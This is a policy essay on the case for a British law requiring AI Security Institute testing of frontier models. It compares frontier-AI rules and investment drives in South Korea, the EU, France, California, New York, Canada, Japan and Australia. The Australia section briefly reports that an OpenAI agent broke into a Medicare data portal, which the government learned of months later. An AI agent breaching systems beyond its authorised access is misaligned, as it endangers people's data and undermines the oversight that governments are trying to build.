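Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for artists' rights over AI, said losing Mythos 5.1 proved that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If AISI doesn't test a model, CAISI may not find everything AISI would have found.

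A statute would help if a developer changed its mind about sharing a model with AISI. The company would have to share it or stop selling it in Britain, and it could not gain an advantage over a more cooperative rival by refusing. A law might also help if the White House asked a developer not to share a model that it wanted to share, because the developer could tell American officials that British law required it to.

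A rule that applied only to models sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Parliament could cover such models by requiring any company that sells a model in Britain to let AISI test all its new ones. But if American export controls made it illegal to share a model with foreigners, a British law could not make it legal, and Anthropic would obey the American government, which can arrest its executives.

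Officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator, according to a December Guardian report cited by Constantin. Part of this fear is presumably about trust, which might suffer less if AISI only tested models and a separate regulator imposed penalties.

The rest of the fear is about Washington, and a separate regulator would not remove it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the American government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. It could see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

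If McBride is right, AISI will lose its early access even if the arrangement stays voluntary, because the White House objects to any foreigner having it. Britain would then be forgoing a law to protect access it was going to lose anyway. If he is too pessimistic, Washington can presumably tolerate British testing, and it is harder to see why it would punish Britain for making the same tests compulsory.

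The EU's experience gives officials a little more support. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, much later than AISI. Reynolds would expect this, because the EU has a frontier law and Britain does not. However, AISI also had three years of experience with these companies, which probably explains much of the difference.

At least one developer, Anthropic, says it wants legislation. After the dispute over Fable 5, it called for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It had already said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Anthropic was thinking mainly of the United States, and it might dislike facing a different law in every country. But a company that accepts a government's right to block a release would look foolish if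 it left Britain over a duty to permit testing.

### What kind of law would put access at risk?

The risk of losing access depends a lot on what the law requires. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March. Under Trump's executive order, American agencies may examine it for up to a month, so the developer plans a worldwide launch on 31 March. If British law requires the developer to let AISI test the model before selling it in Britain, AISI can do so during the same month, and Britain gets the model on the same day as everyone else.

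Now suppose the White House again asks the developer to keep the model from AISI until the American review is over. If AISI then needs two weeks, the developer has to postpone its British launch until 14 April, postpone the launch everywhere, or ignore the White House. Most companies would probably postpone only the British launch. This is the most realistic way Reynolds could be proved right, though the delay would last only a couple of weeks, or longer if Washington kept up its request. It would mostly affect law-abiding British companies, because a criminal in Leeds could use an account registered abroad.

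A law that required AISI's approval would protect Britain more than Labour's original short bill would have, but it would also put Britain's access at much greater risk. AISI had time to produce only interim results before two of Anthropic's launches in 2026. If it had needed to finish its work and give permission, British customers might have waited for months. Developers would also have to worry that AISI might refuse.

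Reynolds is therefore right that a badly designed law could delay frontier models, and that the delay would hurt Britain. There is much weaker evidence that a testing duty would end Britain's access altogether. Developers already let AISI test their models, and a company with a large British business would lose far more by leaving than by being legally required to continue.

Parliament could also handle a conflict with Washington by letting ministers waive the testing duty for a particular model when a foreign government stops the developer from complying. Ministers would have to tell Parliament when they did so. Britain would keep access to the model, and AISI could test it once Washington allowed. The waiver would give the White House some power over a British law, but it already has that power over AISI's voluntary access. A developer that was merely reluctant would have to allow testing,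 which it can now refuse.

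## What happened where governments did regulate frontier developers?

By December 2026 obligations on frontier developers were in force in South Korea, the European Union and California, and New York's were due to start in January 2027. All four governments also wanted AI companies to invest. None of the big American developers has pulled out of these places over the new laws, but most of the laws are light and regulators have hardly begun to enforce them.

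### South Korea's bid to become a maker

South Korea is the nearest match to Britain. It is a middle power that relies on American models and wants national champions, though its economy is about half the size of Britain's. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, when many people in London still expected Labour's short bill before Christmas.

The Korean government has since planned to spend far more than Britain on trying to build a frontier model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reported that the state would put 4.7 trillion won of equity into a single project, possibly through a new company involving the country's best developers. The investment is about five times the size of Britain's Sovereign AI fund. Most of the money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the rest is for training data. Participating companies must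 match the state's investment with private money.

The aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. Officials first ran a contest among Korean companies for a smaller number of chips, but the companies told them that this would never produce a frontier model.

President Lee Jae Myung also asked the National Assembly for 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 figure, according to Stan (2026) in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*. 강 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차…“AI 3강 도약”* that a June 2026 law lets data-centre builders apply for all their permits through one ministry, and exempts smaller AI data centres outside the Seoul region from an assessment of their effect on the electricity grid.

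The June order that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 gave Korean officials another reason to spend on building models at home. Ha Jung-woo, who helps run the president's AI council, cited the order in August when he said that American export controls on the best models could return at any time (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The British business secretary later used the risk of losing access as an argument against a law.

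### What does the Korean law require?

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines two aims that British ministers have kept apart. Its purpose clause mentions human rights and dignity alongside "strengthening national competitiveness", in the translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Korean lawmakers boast that 80% to 90% of the Act promotes the AI industry rather than restricting it, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

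The frontier obligations are in Article 32. A company has to look for risks throughout a model's life, assess them and reduce them. It also needs a system for spotting and handling accidents, and has to send the results to the science minister. These duties apply only if the model meets three conditions, which 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, sets out:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations in total.
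- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The Act covers services from abroad that affect people in Korea, so Article 32 works largely as a market rule. But it would not cover a model that was very good at hacking banks if its training had used only half the threshold amount of computing power. Article 32 also gives Korea's AI Safety Institute no right to test a model before release, the main power Labour's short bill would have given AISI.

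It is unclear whether Article 32 applies to anyone. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the Act came into force on 22 January 2026, the Korean government believed no model in the world met the conditions. This is surprising because the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used more than four times the threshold amount of compute to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Perhaps officials did not accept outside estimates, or thought Grok 3 failed one of the other two conditions. The ministry had expected some models to reach the threshold soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

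The fines are too small to deter a frontier developer. The maximum is 30 million won (about $20,300), which Google's parent company earns in about two seconds. For most breaches, the ministry can fine a company only after it has ignored an order.

The science ministry also has a conflict of interest like the one critics see in Britain. It will receive the safety reports under Article 32, and it is setting up the frontier project in which the state will own shares. If the project succeeds, the ministry will have to judge the safety of a model it helped pay for.

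### How Korean officials softened the law

The ministry promised a draft of the detailed rules by June 2025 and published it in September. In November it announced it would not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect (Ministry of Science and ICT, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Officials have since said they might extend this period, depending on international standards and the market.

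During this period, the ministry will not normally investigate companies either. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes an exception for cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. For now, then, Korean officials will not usually check whether companies are taking the steps the law requires to prevent such harm.

South Korea's government refused to relax the Act further. One lawmaker wanted to delay it until January 2029, and other critics asked the ministry to suspend the duties themselves. According to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025), the ministry rejected a suspension in December 2025 but promised to be flexible.

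The best-documented pressure came from Korean companies. In a survey of 101 AI start-ups that month, 98% said they were not ready to comply. Most would never train a model using close to 10²⁶ calculations. They worried about other parts of the Act, such as labels on AI-generated pictures and the rules for "high-impact" uses like hiring and lending. The government eased enforcement for everyone, so frontier developers also benefited from the start-ups' complaints.

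This matters for the theory of regulatory competition because a start-up in Seoul with Korean customers cannot easily threaten to leave, and it would have to obey the Act even if it did. The government seems to have been protecting domestic companies from paperwork at least as much as trying to keep foreign investors. The American think tank ITIF attacked the computing threshold itself as a blunt obligation in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), but the ministry kept the threshold.

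From the start, civil society groups thought the Act was too weak. A law with no realistic prospect of a fine depends on companies' goodwill, as AISI does. But it has an advantage over a voluntary promise because the ministry can start enforcing it without a new law from the National Assembly. An official told the news site DigitalToday that the government had deferred punishment but not the obligations.

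### What did developers do in Korea?

OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded in Korea. OpenAI launched its Korean business in September 2025 and Anthropic announced a Seoul office the following month, both well after the Act had passed. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with the science ministry that October, covering public services, training and data centres. In June 2026 it agreed to work with Korea's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models, its fourth such agreement after those with the United States, Britain and Japan (DigitalToday).

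Korea requires large foreign AI companies to name a local representative to deal with the ministry, but they were slow to do so. In the spring of 2026, Son found that only Anthropic had registered one, though OpenAI said it would comply. OpenAI had already named a representative under Korea's privacy law, which had a firm deadline.

A ministry official told Son that the companies were worried about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law, not about the fines. A middle power can therefore make developers think hard even with a tiny fine, though the same caution gives them reason to delay.

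By the summer, Korean politicians were trying both to tighten the Act and to loosen it. They proposed nine amendments between late June and early August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would exempt companies from labelling pictures when AI had only changed the background or corrected the colours.

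The Korean government was still clarifying the original text. It aimed to publish new guidance on high-impact AI by January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The headline quotes the view that Korea has no room to slow AI down.

In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described one gap in South Korea's AI Basic Act. A bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that the Act does not apply because the bank provides its customers with loans, not AI (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang did not say that the argument would succeed, only that the government should rule it out. A frontier developer could perhaps make the same argument about a model it uses only for its own research.

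### The European Union's tougher version

The EU's AI Act is much stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers have to test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state.

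Since August 2026, a year after these duties took effect, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, that could be around $12 billion, nearly 600,000 times the maximum fine in Korea.

The EU was also trying to attract AI companies while regulating them. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private investment, including €20 billion for very large data centres. Anthropic announced new offices in Paris and Munich that November, three months after the AI Act's duties began. The Act did not stop Anthropic from expanding in Europe, though nobody can tell how much larger its European business would have been without the Act.

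Developers can show that they meet the duties by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the most powerful models, and objected to other parts.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta gave up an easy way to show that it was complying, but it still had to obey the Act and went on selling in Europe. As the theory predicts for a market rule in a large market, even the developer that disliked the rules most had more to lose by leaving than by staying and arguing.

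The Trump administration also lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. In 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus package postponed the rules for stand-alone AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027. Transparency rules for chatbots still began in August 2026, according to the Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*.

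The EU did not postpone the frontier obligations, partly because they had already taken effect. They also fall on only a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European employers, banks and software firms. As in Korea, politicians made the most concessions on rules that would burden many domestic businesses, whereas Labour's short bill would have burdened almost none.

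### France and Mistral

France provides the strongest evidence that a national champion can change a government's position. In 2022 the French government proposed extending the draft AI Act to general-purpose models. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves so that European developers could compete globally.

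Between those dates OpenAI released ChatGPT, and three French researchers founded Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, was a shareholder. Cédric O, a former digital minister and an early ally of President Macron, became an adviser and shareholder, and Kraus describes him as a co-founder. O warned in 2023 that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much.

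France changed its position a year before Trump won his second election, so pressure from his administration cannot explain it. Kraus thinks Mistral helps explain the change, which seems right. The company was young, a former minister spoke for it, and the state had invested in it. But Mistral cannot be the full explanation, because Italy had no comparable company and signed the same paper. Macron had also supported start-ups since 2017 and might have resisted the rules even without Mistral.

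Mistral's supporters argued that strict rules would stop a small European company from catching up with much richer American ones. Its influence did not depend on a threat to leave France, so the concern differed from the usual fear of losing a data centre to another country. Applying the rules to every company that sells in the market, wherever it is based, does not solve this problem, because a young national champion needs to sell at home too. British ministers would face the same argument if the Sovereign AI fund's investment in Ineffable Intelligence produced a frontier model.

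France lost the main argument in December 2023, when EU negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models, though they exempted open-source models below the top tier from some of them. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that Europe needed lighter rules to protect an independent rival to American companies.

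Mistral lobbied again in July 2025, when its chief executive joined the heads of other large European companies in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the general-purpose rules. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the code of practice anyway. Mistral has survived since then, which suggests that O exaggerated, although the Commission had no power to fine it until August 2026.

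France could not block the duties because it needed the agreement of other governments and the European Parliament. If France had been legislating alone, Mistral might well have avoided them. Britain does legislate alone, so a leading British AI company with the same political connections would face fewer obstacles to blocking similar duties.

### Did developers leave California?

California tried a tougher law first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and to hire outside auditors. It would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it covered any company doing business in California.

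Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His veto message noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. It is unclear how much the warnings about departures influenced him.

Wiener returned with a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not punish employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

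SB 53 even requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Those risks are among the hardest problems on the British committee's list of ten gaps. California can require these summaries with some confidence because the people developing the models live there.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed. In February a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards it had promised. OpenAI denied it, and its willingness to argue over what the law means suggests that it was not planning to escape the law.

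Technology companies do sometimes leave California. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but he blamed a law about schools and children's gender identity. A developer that moved to Texas would still have been subject to most of SB 53 if it continued to do business in California.

### New York's copy

New York's RAISE Act is a better comparison for Britain in some ways. The state has a smaller economy than Britain, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters elsewhere. New York also spends money to attract AI research, notably through Empire AI, a public computing project with about $500 million of public and private funding.

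Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after negotiating weaker terms. CSIS reports that a requirement for outside audits met "fierce opposition" and was dropped from the final text. Fines also fell from as much as $30 million to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version uses much the same thresholds as California's SB 53, so a developer that already complies with that law has little extra to do. New York's law is stricter in one respect, as it requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

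New York's duties begin in January 2027, and by mid-November 2026 the state had started registering the companies they cover, according to 김. No developer has announced that it will leave the state or stop selling there.

Both states acted against the wishes of the White House. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that same month. Illinois later went further, approving a law that requires outside audits. American states have constitutional protections against Washington that Britain lacks, but they also depend on federal money for a large part of their budgets.

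### Why is a home government different?

California has an advantage that no middle power shares, because leading developers are based there and would find it hard to leave. To move out of San Francisco, OpenAI would have to persuade thousands of employees to relocate, and many could take jobs at nearby rivals instead, whereas it could punish Britain by cancelling a data centre it had not started building. In the United States, developers have turned to politics, as Hirschman's theory predicts when leaving is hard. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

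American states also regulate part of the world's largest AI market. A developer could stop selling in Britain more easily than in New York, because many of its business customers have staff in every American state and would not accept a product that did not work in one of them.

For these reasons, California's experience shows little about how developers would treat a strict rule in London. A modest rule would be easier to comply with, since developers could reuse much of the work they do to meet Californian and EU law. Britain would add new requirements only if it went beyond those laws, for example by giving AISI a right to test models before release.

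### The governments that held back

Canada came close to a general AI law. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 and later proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament as he prepared to resign. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he wanted to focus less on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

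By then Canada had set aside C$2 billion for computing power and promised up to C$240 million of it to Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own language models. Canada looks a lot like Britain, with a national champion, a missing bill and a minister who talks mostly about growth. But the Canadian bill died because of a political crisis, and many Canadian critics had opposed it for being vague and leaving too much to ministers. Competition for investment may better explain why Solomon did not revive the bill than why it failed.

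Japan chose soft law. Its AI promotion act, passed in May 2025, asks companies to cooperate with the government and contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, so the main risk to a company is damage to its reputation. Japan had already promised more than ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by 2030, and OpenAI had opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024. This fits the claim that courting developers discourages binding rules, but courtship may not explain Japan's choice, because its ministries have long preferred guidance to penalties in many industries, including ones that cannot move abroad.

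In 2024 Australia's government proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it dropped them in favour of existing law. The same week, OpenAI and the data-centre company NextDC announced plans for a site in Sydney worth A$7 billion. At that point, Australia looked like another country that had given up on regulation while chasing investment.

An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Ministers thought OpenAI had told them too little. In November, 김 reported, they announced that frontier developers would face independent assessments and compulsory incident reporting as a condition of doing business in Australia, with a new regulator to oversee them. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, still described AI as an enormous opportunity.

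Australia has not yet decided which developers the law will cover, how large the fines will be or when the law will start. British ministers made a similar promise in July 2024 that has not produced a law, so it is too early to count Australia's promise as a frontier law. But Albanese's government made it while a very large OpenAI investment was still at stake, so fear of losing investment probably did not determine its policy.

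### How many cases fit?

In the table, a government fits the claim if it courted AI investment and imposed no binding obligations on frontier developers. A middle power that passed weak obligations fits partly.

| Government | Frontier obligations | Training threshold | Maximum fine | In force | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks, handle accidents, report to the minister | 10²⁶ and two other conditions | 30 million won | January 2026, with most fines on hold | Partly |
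| EU | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | 10²⁵, or designation | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025, enforceable a year later | No, but a very large market |
| California | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | 10²⁶, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No, but home to developers |
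| New York | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as California | $3 million | January 2027 | No, but part of the home market |
| Australia | Independent assessment and incident reports, both planned | Undecided | Undecided | No date | Until 2026 |
| Canada | None in the 2025 record | None | None | Bill died in January 2025 | Yes |
| Japan | None | None | None | Promotion law passed in May 2025 | Yes |

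Of the seven, Canada and Japan fit the pattern, South Korea fits partly, and Australia fitted until an AI agent broke into a government website. The other three, which are not middle powers acting alone, do not fit. France would probably have fitted too if it had not needed the agreement of the rest of the EU.

South Korea courted frontier developers and also placed duties on them, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices there. This disproves the strongest version of the claim, that a middle power cannot do both. The weaker version, that courting developers leads middle powers to adopt later or lighter rules, fits most of these cases reasonably well.

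It is much harder to say whether the courting caused the lighter rules. If it did, the governments that spent most should have regulated least. But South Korea, the only one of the four countries with a law, is spending more on a single frontier model than Canada set aside for its whole computing programme. Four countries are also too few to separate the effect of investment from their other differences, such as Canada's political crisis, Japan's habit of soft regulation and the unprepared start-ups in Seoul. For most of this period, the US government was also pressing other countries to regulate American technology companies lightly, so any of the four might have avoided stricter rules for that reason.

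The developers' behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because they stayed in places where the rules required little of them or where they had a lot to lose by leaving. None of these governments has made a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model, so nobody knows how a developer would respond if a middle power did. The existing laws will be a better test in 2027, when New York's duties begin and South Korea has to decide whether to start imposing fines.
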